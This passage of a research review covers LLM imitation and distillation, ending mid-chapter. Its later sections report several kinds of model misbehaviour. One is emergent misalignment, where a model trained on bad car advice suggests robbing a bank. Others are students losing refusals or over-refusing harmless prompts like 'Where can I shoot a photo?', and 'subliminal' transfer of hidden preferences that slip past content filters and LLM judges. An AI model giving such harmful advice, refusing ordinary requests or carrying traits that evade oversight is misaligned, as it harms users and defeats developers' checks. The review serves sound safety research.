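The team distinguished broad imitation, which tries to copy everything a teacher can do, from narrow imitation of a single task. For broad imitation, they collected ChatGPT answers that users had already made public: about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research collection, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on the chat service Discord.

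For narrow imitation, the Berkeley researchers chose Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions with short answers, such as "who sang the rap song change clothes" (Jay-Z). They started with ten question-answer pairs from the benchmark. They then repeatedly showed ChatGPT five pairs and asked for similar ones, much as in Self-Instruct, until they had 6,000 more.

The students were the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA. The team trained them on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens, in a single pass over the data.

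About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer. The researchers left out prompts about code because crowd workers couldn't check the answers reliably. The researchers also ran three benchmarks: the MMLU exam, Natural Questions and the HumanEval programming problems.

### High ratings and falling accuracy

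Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But broad imitation lowered the scores of both LLaMA models on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad imitation | 10 | 15 |
| Narrow imitation | 22 | 27 |

Broad imitation didn't improve the MMLU or HumanEval scores either, and adding more of the same data didn't help. A larger base model improved both the benchmark scores and the ratings. Gudibande and colleagues therefore advised open-source developers to build better base models instead of collecting more of ChatGPT's answers.

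The benchmark counts only exact matches with a short reference answer, and the broad data trained LLaMA to write long, conversational answers, so the fall from 20 to 15 doesn't show that the model lost facts. The team suspects a conflict between the style of the training data and the style of the tests.

The rise to 27 closes seven of the eleven points between LLaMA 13B and ChatGPT, but 6,000 generated questions can't have contained many of the answers in the test. Narrow imitation probably taught LLaMA to give, in the benchmark's format, facts it had already learned. This fits the team's view of fine-tuning, which is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis.

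### What the students copied

In one published example, ChatGPT and the student both answered a question about how two reinforcement learning methods differ. Each wrote an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly right, but every difference the student listed was wrong, which few crowd workers would notice.

The team measured the resemblance by comparing each model's answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same questions. The last column compares two ChatGPT answers to each question, which gives a practical upper limit.

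| Measure | LLaMA | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Overlap in words | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation in length | –0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

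The students fully acquired the authoritative tone within the first 20 million tokens, and their use of lists was nearly indistinguishable from ChatGPT's after 150 million. They also produced less toxic text as the data grew, because they learned to decline requests as ChatGPT does. The team consider this a benefit, since it saves developers the cost of human annotation.

GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers' but favoured ChatGPT slightly more. A confident, well-organised wrong answer can therefore mislead both a hurried person and a model acting as judge.

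### Does a better-informed teacher teach guessing?

Gudibande and colleagues also suggest that developers may want to avoid imitating better models. They take the argument from John Schulman, Leo Gao and Yoav Goldberg. Suppose a demonstration pairs a question about a minor novelist's birth year with the teacher's answer, 1874. If the student's parameters already contain the date, training strengthens the link between the question and the stored fact. If they don't, the student can still lower its loss by writing a plausible year, and after thousands of such examples it learns to do this whenever someone asks for one. A teacher with far more stored facts than its student will supply many examples whose answers the student lacks.

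Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the argument, which the Berkeley paper did not, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked Google's base model PaLM 2-S a large set of factual questions, each 170 times with varying examples in the prompt. They called a fact unknown if the model never answered correctly. Then they fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

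The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly, and learning them did damage. Across all the training runs, test accuracy closely followed

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

where $k$ is the number of known examples that the model has learned to answer, as a share of the whole dataset, and $u$ is the same for unknown examples. Take a dataset that is half unknown. When the model has learned 90% of the known half and 10% of the unknown half, the formula gives 36.9 + 7.3 × 0.45 – 8.3 × 0.05 = 39.8%. When it has learned everything, accuracy falls to 36.4%.

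The worst case was training on unknown facts alone. After 50 passes through the data, the model correctly answered only 55.8% of the questions it had originally got right every time. When training stopped at the best point, usually after five to ten passes, the figure was 95.6%. In the mixed datasets, stopping early made the unknown examples practically harmless.

The Berkeley student models made only one pass through their data, so guessing seems unlikely to have caused most of the drop on Natural Questions, although the models and training settings differ. A mismatch in style is the simpler explanation.

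*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the imitation paper, comes closer to showing the guessing directly. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, with the correct answers to unfamiliar questions split evenly between B and C. On new unfamiliar questions, the model's choices approached the same even split, whatever the right answer was, but it still favoured the right answer on familiar ones.

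They then tried a remedy with TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. In the training data, they replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know". The trained model gave that reply more often when a question was less familiar. When they instead assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels at random, the model gave the reply about equally often for familiar and unfamiliar questions. A developer could thus imitate a better-informed teacher more safely by first checking which of the teacher's answers the student could have given.

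*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes much of the damage to interference between new facts and stored ones. After a model learned that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning that "Loc_fcfb42" is in Greece had no such effect, even when the model learned many facts of this kind. A general habit of guessing should have caused mistakes in both cases, so guessing can't account for all the damage. Both explanations can hold if models guess on questions they could never answer, as in Kang and colleagues' tests, and interference damages answers they used to get right.

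### From explanations to reasoning traces

Microsoft researchers replied to the Berkeley paper within weeks. In *Orca* (2023), Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues argued that earlier students had copied style because their training answers seldom explained anything. They instructed ChatGPT and GPT-4 to answer several million requests from the FLAN collection with step-by-step explanations, then trained LLaMA 13B on the answers to produce the Orca model. On BIG-bench Hard, Orca more than doubled Vicuna 13B's score and matched ChatGPT, but trailed GPT-4.

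Orca's results were a clear counterexample to the idea that imitation can't improve problem solving. They were weaker evidence against the Berkeley paper as a whole, which argued that matching ChatGPT would take an enormous dataset. Orca's dataset was dozens of times larger than Berkeley's broad imitation dataset, and its tasks were much more similar to the tests than ShareGPT conversations are.

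The strongest evidence came in 2025 from reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that learned to do this mainly by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then used R1 to generate 800,000 examples and fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama students on them, without reinforcement learning. AIME is a mathematics competition for American school students, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

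| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| R1 student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| R1 student, Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| R1 student, Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1 student, Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
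| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The answers were graded for correctness, so a confident style can't have raised the scores. The two 32B rows are the fairest comparison, because DeepSeek also trained a Qwen2.5 32B base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and it scored worse than the distilled one. The smallest student beat GPT-4o by a wide margin in mathematics but lost badly on GPQA's science questions, which need more stored knowledge.

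A strong base model needs few examples. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), training on 920 examples from R1 raised Qwen2.5 32B's score on AIME 2024 from 16.8% to 61.2%. Three versions of the same model trained only by reinforcement learning, on 8,000 to 57,000 problems, scored between 27.3% and 50.6%. The distillation examples included old AIME problems, which gave the student practice with that kind of question, but 920 solutions are too few to teach much new mathematics.

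Small students gain less than large ones from so little data. According to *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025), training on 1,000 curated examples brought a 32B model to 36.7% on AIME but a 1.5B model to only 6.7%. DeepSeek's 1.5B student scored 40.0% on the same test after training on far more data. However, the list of models in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows that it also started from a base model specialised in mathematics, so the amount of data can't explain the whole difference. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes small students that imitate the look of long reasoning, repeating themselves and rechecking their work without ever giving an answer. The Berkeley students also copied their teacher's style, though they picked up lists and summaries rather than phrases like "wait, let me check".

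For *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) made an open dataset of this kind, running over 1,000 experiments to choose its questions, answers and teacher. The final version has 1.2 million examples, with answers by QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. The student, OpenThinker3-7B, scored 53% on AIME 2025 and 54% on GPQA Diamond.

Guha and colleagues report that this beats DeepSeek's 7B student by 15.3 points on AIME and 20.5 on GPQA Diamond. The GPQA Diamond lead is doubtful because they measured DeepSeek's student at 33.2%, while DeepSeek had reported 49.1%. Using DeepSeek's figure would reduce the lead to under five points. The AIME result is more convincing because Guha and colleagues had kept that exam out of their experiments.

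They also found that R1 was a worse teacher than QwQ-32B, although R1 did better on the benchmarks. More surprisingly, none of their many ways of discarding wrong answers improved the student significantly.

### Learning from wrong solutions

Fine-tuning on wrong solutions can improve students' mathematics scores almost as much as fine-tuning on correct ones, which suggests that the improvement doesn't come from learning the mathematics in the solutions. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, had Qwen3-4B attempt 3,000 problems 16 times each. They fine-tuned one set of students on the 22,222 attempts that reached the right answer and another on the 25,778 that didn't. On mathematics tests, the second set reached 97.7% of the first set's accuracy and 94.7% of its improvement over the untrained models.

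The variety of problems also mattered little. With the total number of attempts held roughly constant, 500 problems worked as well as 16,000. Yu and colleagues conclude that students mainly learn a way of working, such as dividing a problem into parts and sustaining a long derivation, and apply it to what they already know. The experiment is hard to reconcile with the idea that students absorb the teacher's facts. It doesn't show that they can learn from nonsense, though, because a solution with a wrong final answer may still have mostly correct steps.

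Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, separated facts from skill more strictly. For facts, they used tables of random digits, which a model can only memorise. The skill was combining several lookups in a branching calculation when the student had practised only straight chains. They used on-policy distillation, in which the student trains on answers it has written itself. Ye and colleagues used the same method to replace a prompt.

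On average across four base models, students of a teacher with the extra skill solved 79.1% of problems with unfamiliar branching patterns, compared with 0.7% for a control group. Students of a teacher with extra facts recalled only 13.1% of them. A test with real questions showed a similar but smaller difference. Accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 17.4% to 23.9%, while accuracy on facts from 2026 fell from 11.3% to 9.6%, even though the teacher's accuracy on those facts was 84.6%.

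The cause was largely the loss. Let $s_v$ and $q_v$ be the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to a token $v$. On-policy distillation usually minimises the reverse divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(s\,\|\,q)$. The alternative is the forward divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,s)$. Each pushes up the student's score for $v$ by a different amount:

$$\text{forward: } q_v - s_v \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } s_v\left(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(s\,\|\,q) - \ln\frac{s_v}{q_v}\right)$$

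Suppose the right digit is 7. The teacher gives it a probability of 0.91 and each of the other nine digits 0.01, while the student gives it 0.01 and each of the others 0.11. The forward push on 7 is 0.90, but the reverse push is only 0.07 because it is multiplied by the student's probability for 7. When Tang and Yang switched to the forward version, recall rose from 11% to 54% for Qwen3-4B and from 33% to 94% for Gemma 2 2B.

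Ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's text minimizes, on average, the forward KL divergence between teacher and student. Alpaca-style imitation can therefore pass on facts if the student is trained on them often enough. But ShareGPT conversations contain only a tiny fraction of the knowledge encoded in ChatGPT.

*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) examined the individual reasoning steps of models trained on medical reasoning. Their final answers became more accurate, but the error rate within most kinds of step rose by 15.6 to 20.4 percentage points. The steps had more errors even when the answer was right, so a doctor who reads the reasoning to decide whether to trust the answer would be worse off.

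### Which of the 2023 claims still hold

The claim about knowledge has held up best. Broad imitation on the scale of Alpaca or the Berkeley data adds few facts, and no later experiment here contradicts that. Gudibande and colleagues guessed that closing the gap would take data closer to the scale of pretraining. He, Yen and colleagues (2026) give this some support in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*. When they trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch on 100 billion tokens, moderate use of a teacher's probabilities improved both reasoning and factual recall. When they did the same with a model already trained on four trillion tokens, reasoning improved but recall was worse than with ordinary training.

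Their explanation is that a well-trained student has already learned the easy facts. When the test questions are ranked by the teacher's certainty, the student knew 67% of the facts in the most certain fifth and 5% in the least certain fifth. The facts it still lacks are mostly ones the teacher is unsure of, so the teacher's answers add little.

Imitation can substantially improve problem solving, contrary to the earlier claim. The students trained on R1's outputs are the clearest example, and they also show that the division into broad and narrow imitation is too coarse. Their training concentrated on reasoning, but they solved new problems in several subjects, whereas narrow imitation of Natural Questions had improved one kind of short answer. Imitation seems to improve problem solving when the data demonstrates a procedure that the student can reuse, and a ShareGPT conversation usually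 gives only the result.

Gudibande and colleagues also expected the teacher's ability to be a rough upper limit for an imitator. This limit applies only to students trained purely by imitation, and even some of those exceed it. NVIDIA's early Nemotron surpassed its teacher, Mixtral, partly because it had a better base model. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* reports that further reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's 32B student on AIME 2024 from 72.6% to 79.7%, nearly matching R1.

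Later students learned far more from their teachers than the paper predicted, but its advice to build better base models looks sound. After training on the same data from R1, the 32B Qwen student solved two and a half times as many AIME problems as the 1.5B one.

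## Safety behaviour and hidden traits inherited from the teacher

The Berkeley student models learned from ChatGPT to decline some requests. A student model can copy a refusal only if someone has asked the teacher for something it refuses. Alpaca's generated tasks seldom include such requests, so models trained on them got many examples of how text-davinci-003 handles everyday requests but few of what it declines. Student models can also acquire traits that nobody can find by reading the training data.

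### How safely Alpaca's students behaved

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 examples from the cleaned Alpaca dataset and then gave it malicious instructions. They read the first 50 answers and found 44 unsafe. This fits the HHH results, where Alpaca 65B scored only 0.05 higher than plain LLaMA on harmlessness.

The model usually rejected a prejudiced claim when the researchers asked for its opinion with a question beginning "Do you think that", but it wrote an argument for the same claim when told to.

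To make a student model more cautious, Bianchi and colleagues took 2,000 questions that hired workers had written to provoke harmful answers from a model. GPT-3.5-turbo reworded them as instructions and wrote safe responses, mostly refusals, which the researchers reviewed. Adding 100 of these to 20,000 Alpaca examples made the student's answers less harmful, and adding 500 to 1,000 made them much less harmful. General quality didn't noticeably change. On part of AlpacaEval, the win rate was 30.2% without safety examples, 34.2% with 500 and 33.0% with 2,000, differences small enough to be chance.

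Too many safety examples caused needless refusals. Bianchi and colleagues tested the student on 50 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" With 2,000 safety examples in its training data, the student responded to more than half of these prompts as if they were unsafe. The researchers suspect that the training data had too few harmless requests like these.

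The students had partly learned to refuse a type of sentence, so those trained on the original questions, such as how to break into a house, complied with harmful instructions more often than those trained on the reworded versions.

Guanaco, which was trained on the human-written Open Assistant data, gave unsafe answers to 24 of the same 50 malicious instructions. It sometimes warned that an act might be illegal and then explained how to do it. The comparison is loose because Guanaco had a different prompt, but it suggests that a student model's safety depends more on which requests the data includes than on whether people or models wrote the answers.

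### Losing refusals through harmless fine-tuning

LLaMA was a base model, so it had no trained refusals for fine-tuning to weaken. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which their developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instruction data weakened those refusals, although less than fine-tuning on harmful data did.

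The harmless datasets included Alpaca and Dolly. People wrote the examples in Dolly, so generated text can't be the only cause of the weaker safety behaviour. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with it. The second explanation is plausible because almost every example in such a dataset shows the assistant doing what the user asked.

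An obvious remedy is to include refusals in the new training data. Tülu 3's developers did this on a large scale, and their model was much less safe when trained without those examples. But they and Bianchi's team both started from base models, so neither result shows how many refusals are needed to keep a finished assistant cautious during further training.

### When bad advice spreads to other subjects

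A teacher's faults in one subject can also affect how a student behaves in others. In OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and then write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning another copy of GPT-4o on the wrong answers made it give harmful responses on unrelated subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and running a Ponzi scheme. Training on the correct answers had no such effect.

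Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones, and a filter is more likely to miss them. In mixtures of good and bad health advice, the wider harm appeared once 25% of the answers were subtly wrong. With computer code, it appeared once 75% of the examples were insecure. A model trained on insecure code gave almost no harmful answers after further training on just 120 examples of secure code.

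Nearly half of Self-Instruct's examples also contain errors, but GPT-3 wasn't told to answer badly. In the OpenAI experiment, GPT-4o wrote wrong answers on request, and its text may have carried other signs of that request. Such signs can't be the whole explanation, because reinforcement learning that merely rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on ordinary data written by people, and saw broad misbehaviour only when the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original was slightly misaligned.

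### A preference passed on through numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger kind of inheritance, which they called subliminal learning. The usual experiment has five steps:

1. The researchers give a teacher model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes every conversation. It might begin "You love owls. You think about owls all the time."
2. They ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers.
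3. A program discards any response that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tune a student on the remaining lists. The student is a copy of the same model without the system prompt.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, in many different wordings.

A control student trains the same way on numbers from a teacher with no special preference. This separates the effect of the owl prompt from any effect of training on numbers alone.

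*Nature* published the work in April 2026. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that students of GPT-4.1 named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control. The preference also passed through computer code. In another experiment, a misaligned teacher's student still produced harmful outputs even though the researchers had also removed numbers with negative associations.

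van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and confirmed the general result. They also tried politicians. The control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of a teacher prompted to favour him did so in about 78%. The second kind of training also made Qwen less likely to refuse to name a politician, whereas the control training left its refusals at the original 20–25%.

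The effect varied widely. Students picked up preferences for politicians more strongly than preferences for animals, and number lists transmitted preferences better than chess moves did. When its teacher favoured elephants, dogs or tigers, Qwen became less likely to name that animal.

### Why the starting model matters

According to *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), Cloud and colleagues also proved that a student that starts close enough to its teacher will acquire the teacher's trait.

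A model with only two parameters illustrates how a student can inherit a trait that its training data never mentions. Suppose the model's number lists depend on the first parameter, and its liking for owls depends on the sum of both. The teacher is a copy of this model trained to like owls, which raises its first parameter by 2 and its second by 1. A student that starts from the original values can match the teacher's number lists only by raising its own first parameter by 2, which gives it two-thirds of the teacher's added liking for owls. If the student were an unrelated model, its first parameter might have no effect on its liking for owls, and matching the lists would not pass on the trait.

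More generally, let $\Delta$ be the teacher's small change from the shared starting point. Let $J$ describe how the outputs on the training prompts respond to each parameter, and let $\eta$ be the step size. If the student minimises the squared difference from the teacher's outputs, its first step is approximately

$$\delta = \eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

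The product $\delta\cdot\Delta$ can't be negative, so the student's first step never goes against the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about. In the example, $\Delta = (2, 1)$ and $J = (1, 0)$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the first step $\delta$ is $(0.2, 0)$ and the product is 0.4.

The proof covers only one small training step, but fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment* studies many steps in a small network that recognises handwritten digits, and attributes the transfer in that network to the same alignment persisting during training. The proof also assumes that the teacher's parameters have changed, but the owl-loving teacher has the same parameters as the student, plus an extra prompt.

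*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that prompting a teacher with a system prompt is roughly like adding one fixed vector to its activations, the numbers it computes while reading and writing. Researchers generated data with a vector for cats, and students trained on that data named cats about 20 times as often as the original model. Removing the vector's contribution from the training data prevented the transfer.

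A shared starting model now looks less necessary than it did in 2025. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models with different starting parameters, pretraining data, sizes and architectures, sometimes in only one direction. But other researchers have found the effect weak between different base models, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) still describes it as most consistent when teacher and student share a base model.

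### How much depends on the training settings

A student doesn't always pick up its teacher's traits, even when both are built on the same model. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral 8B with any trait or task. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found no effect in Llama 3.1.

The title of Nief and colleagues' paper refers to low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less computing power. It freezes the model's parameters and trains a small addition to them, whose "rank" limits how many independent directions the change can take. They reported that subliminal learning was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. If so, developers could avoid it by using full fine-tuning.

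Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute this. Nief's team had trained every rank with the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, but low ranks need larger steps. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, the lowest ranks passed on the preference most strongly. With 25,800 number lists, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned one 3%. With 500,000 different lists, the fully fine-tuned student also acquired a strong preference. Repeating a small dataset did not have the same effect.

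For each rank, Feng and colleagues reported results for the learning rate that gave the strongest preference while the student still wrote coherent text, so an ordinary developer might see a weaker effect.

Nief and colleagues also found that an inherited trait can depend on the system prompt. They trained Qwen on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. The student's answers mentioned wolves up to 97.9% of the time with that prompt, but only 0.9% of the time with Qwen's default prompt. A safety test could therefore miss an inherited trait if it uses a different system prompt from the one in training.

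Studies also disagree over remedies. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a penalty for departing from the base model's predictions, strongest early in training and relaxed later. In models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, this greatly reduced the inherited trait and preserved much of the improvement on the intended task. Paraphrasing the data worked less consistently. However, Feng and colleagues found that penalizing the size of the parameter change made the transfer stronger. Both results may be right, since the penalties differ in what they restrict and when, but developers can't assume that every restraint on fine-tuning will help.

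*On Mitigation* also reports that fine-tuning on data from a teacher with no special preference can change a student's preferences. A change from the base model therefore doesn't prove that the teacher had the trait, so an evaluation needs a control student.

### What filters can and can't remove

The filters used on generated instruction data inspect its content for wrong answers, repeated tasks and unsafe responses. In the number experiments, every example that reached the student was valid by these standards. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's lists from the control's. Given one list of each kind, it would pick out the teacher's about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A statistical check may do better in other cases, since *Tracing Subliminal Learning* finds that the frequencies of the numbers carry much of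 the signal in some models.

Experiments with ordinary language come closer to real instruction data. In one, which Feng and colleagues call phantom transfer, a teacher is prompted to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, and then answers Alpaca's instructions. Rules and an LLM judge remove answers that refer to the target. Although the judge is given the target and checks for subtle hints, students trained on the remaining answers still acquire the preference.

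This happens partly because the filtering isn't thorough enough. Later work found that the filtered answers keep slight traces of the preference, which people and LLM judges can often identify. These traces could also explain why phantom transfer works between different model families. A better content filter might catch them, but it would have no meaning to inspect in a list of numbers.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) limits the content more tightly by having the teacher paraphrase existing text. With GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student, two of five preferences transferred strongly, two weakly and one not significantly. The researchers can't rule out small differences in meaning, and they did not test traits that matter for safety.

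A model that selects data can pass on a preference without writing any of it. In logit-linear selection, a model with and without an owl prompt scores pairs of responses from an existing preference dataset:

$$w = \log\frac{\pi(r^+\mid p,s)}{\pi(r^-\mid p,s)} - \log\frac{\pi(r^+\mid p)}{\pi(r^-\mid p)}$$

Here $p$ is the request, $s$ the owl prompt, $r^+$ the preferred response and $r^-$ the rejected one. $\pi$ is the probability the model gives a response. If the two responses are equally probable without the owl prompt, and the preferred one is twice as probable as the other with it, then $w = \ln 2 = 0.69$. Feng and colleagues trained students by DPO on the highest-scoring pairs, and some of the students acquired the preference for owls. The pairs came from collections such as Open Assistant, so even human-written text can pass on a model's preference if the model's scores are used to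 select it. But this score was designed to measure agreement with the owl prompt, so an ordinary quality rating, such as ChatGPT's scores for AlpaGasus, may not have the same effect.

Researchers deliberately gave all these teachers a trait, usually a simple preference. None of the experiments showed an unintended trait passing subliminally through an existing instruction dataset. By contrast, Bianchi's and Qi's teams found unsafe behaviour after training on data that developers actually use.

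Some methods in use meet the conditions for subliminal learning. Self-Align has almost the same design as the owl experiment, since LLaMA answers with a special prompt and a copy of LLaMA learns from the answers without it. The copy is meant to learn the principles in the prompt, but it could pick up the prompt's other effects too. Magpie-Air's teacher and student both come from Llama-3-8B, and the student trained on 300,000 different examples, although the negative result for the closely related Llama 3.1 suggests a lower risk for this pair. Repeated rounds would not quickly remove an inherited trait, since *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that when a trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly over later generations.

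Developers can also examine the student's activations instead of its data. Wang and colleagues found a pattern in GPT-4o's activations that is associated with toxic characters in fiction and other text. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, this pattern became noticeably more active, even though the model still gave no harmful answers on their behavioural test. But they found the pattern using models already known to be misaligned, and a developer checking for an unknown trait would not know which pattern to watch.

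## Judging a student with its teacher: the preference leakage experiments

A student model picks up its teacher's writing style, and developers often use that teacher, or a closely related model, to judge the student. If the judge favors that style, the student's score rises whether or not its answers are better. GPT-4 judged the comparisons behind the main win rates for WizardLM, Humpback and Dromedary, often against models that had been trained on output from ChatGPT or another OpenAI model.

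### OpenAI's models on every side of AlpacaEval

Stanford researchers built AlpacaEval to measure progress on Alpaca. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the benchmark's instructions as representative of what people typed into Alpaca's web demo, though many came from the Self-Instruct test set. Alpaca's teacher, text-davinci-003, was the first reference model, and GPT-4 was the judge.

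In this test, GPT-4 compared answers from a student trained on Alpaca-GPT4 to imitate it with answers from an older OpenAI model. That student's five-point lead over the one trained on Open Assistant could reflect better answers, different lengths or GPT-4's preference for its own style, and the win rate alone can't separate these explanations.

AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo both to write the reference answers and to judge other models' answers against them. If GPT-4 Turbo's judgments are biased towards its own text, every other model's win rate falls, though probably by less for students that write like GPT-4.

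*RainbowPO* (2024) reports that AlpacaEval's developers validated it against 20,000 human annotations. AlpacaEval could agree with people on average and still be biased towards one group of models, especially if the sample included few of that group's answers.

### Length, self-preference and leakage

A judge with a length bias tends to pick the longer of two answers, whoever wrote them. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defines self-preference as a model rating its own outputs above other texts that human annotators consider equally good. In preference leakage, the judge wrote neither answer but tends to favor the one from a student model trained on text from the judge or a related model.

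Preference leakage is harder to detect than a judge's bias toward long answers or toward its own answers, because detecting it takes knowledge of the training data, which many developers don't publish. Anyone can measure the length of an answer, and a leaderboard shows whether the judge is also one of the models being ranked.

Dubois and colleagues briefly tested self-preference by repeating part of AlpacaEval with other judges. Claude 3 Opus gave itself a win rate of 43.3%, compared with 40.4% from GPT-4 Turbo, and scored three other models lower than GPT-4 Turbo did. Mistral Large gave itself 45.5%, compared with 32.7% from GPT-4 Turbo, but it also scored the other models about seven points higher on average, so only about six of its 13 extra points look like self-preference. GPT-4 Turbo may also have favored its own reference answers. All three judges ranked the five models in the same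 order.

### How AlpacaEval corrects for length

Length was the easiest of these biases to exploit. Dubois and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo won 64.3% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers when prompted to give as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when prompted to be concise.

Their correction estimates what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's choices, here in a slightly simplified notation:

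$$P(\text{win}) = \operatorname{logistic}\left(\theta + \phi\,\tanh\frac{\Delta}{\sigma} + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. Here $\theta$ is the model's general advantage over the reference model, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\phi$ is how strongly the judge favors longer answers. The function $\tanh$ levels off, so a huge difference in length has little more effect than a large one. The last term adjusts for the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of each instruction $x$. After fitting the regression, the program sets $\Delta$ to zero and averages the resulting probabilities over all 805 instructions.

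Suppose a model has $\theta = -0.4$ and $\phi = 0.8$, its answers are always one standard deviation longer than the reference's, and the last term is zero. The length term adds 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61 to $\theta$, which gives a win rate of 55%. Without that term the win rate is 40%, so the model wins most comparisons only because its answers are longer.

The correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range of win rates from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, from 0.94 to 0.98, although a bootstrap test of the increase gave a p-value of 0.07. The corrected win rate can still be manipulated. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) raised one model's length-controlled win rate from 23% to 29% by changing only the length requested in the instructions.

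Dubois and colleagues suggest adding terms to the regression for other biases. This can't work for preference leakage without a second judge. Length varies from one instruction to the next, so the regression can separate its effect from $\theta$. A model's teacher is the same for all 805 instructions, so any benefit from being related to the judge becomes part of $\theta$ and looks like quality.

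### Three teachers that also judge

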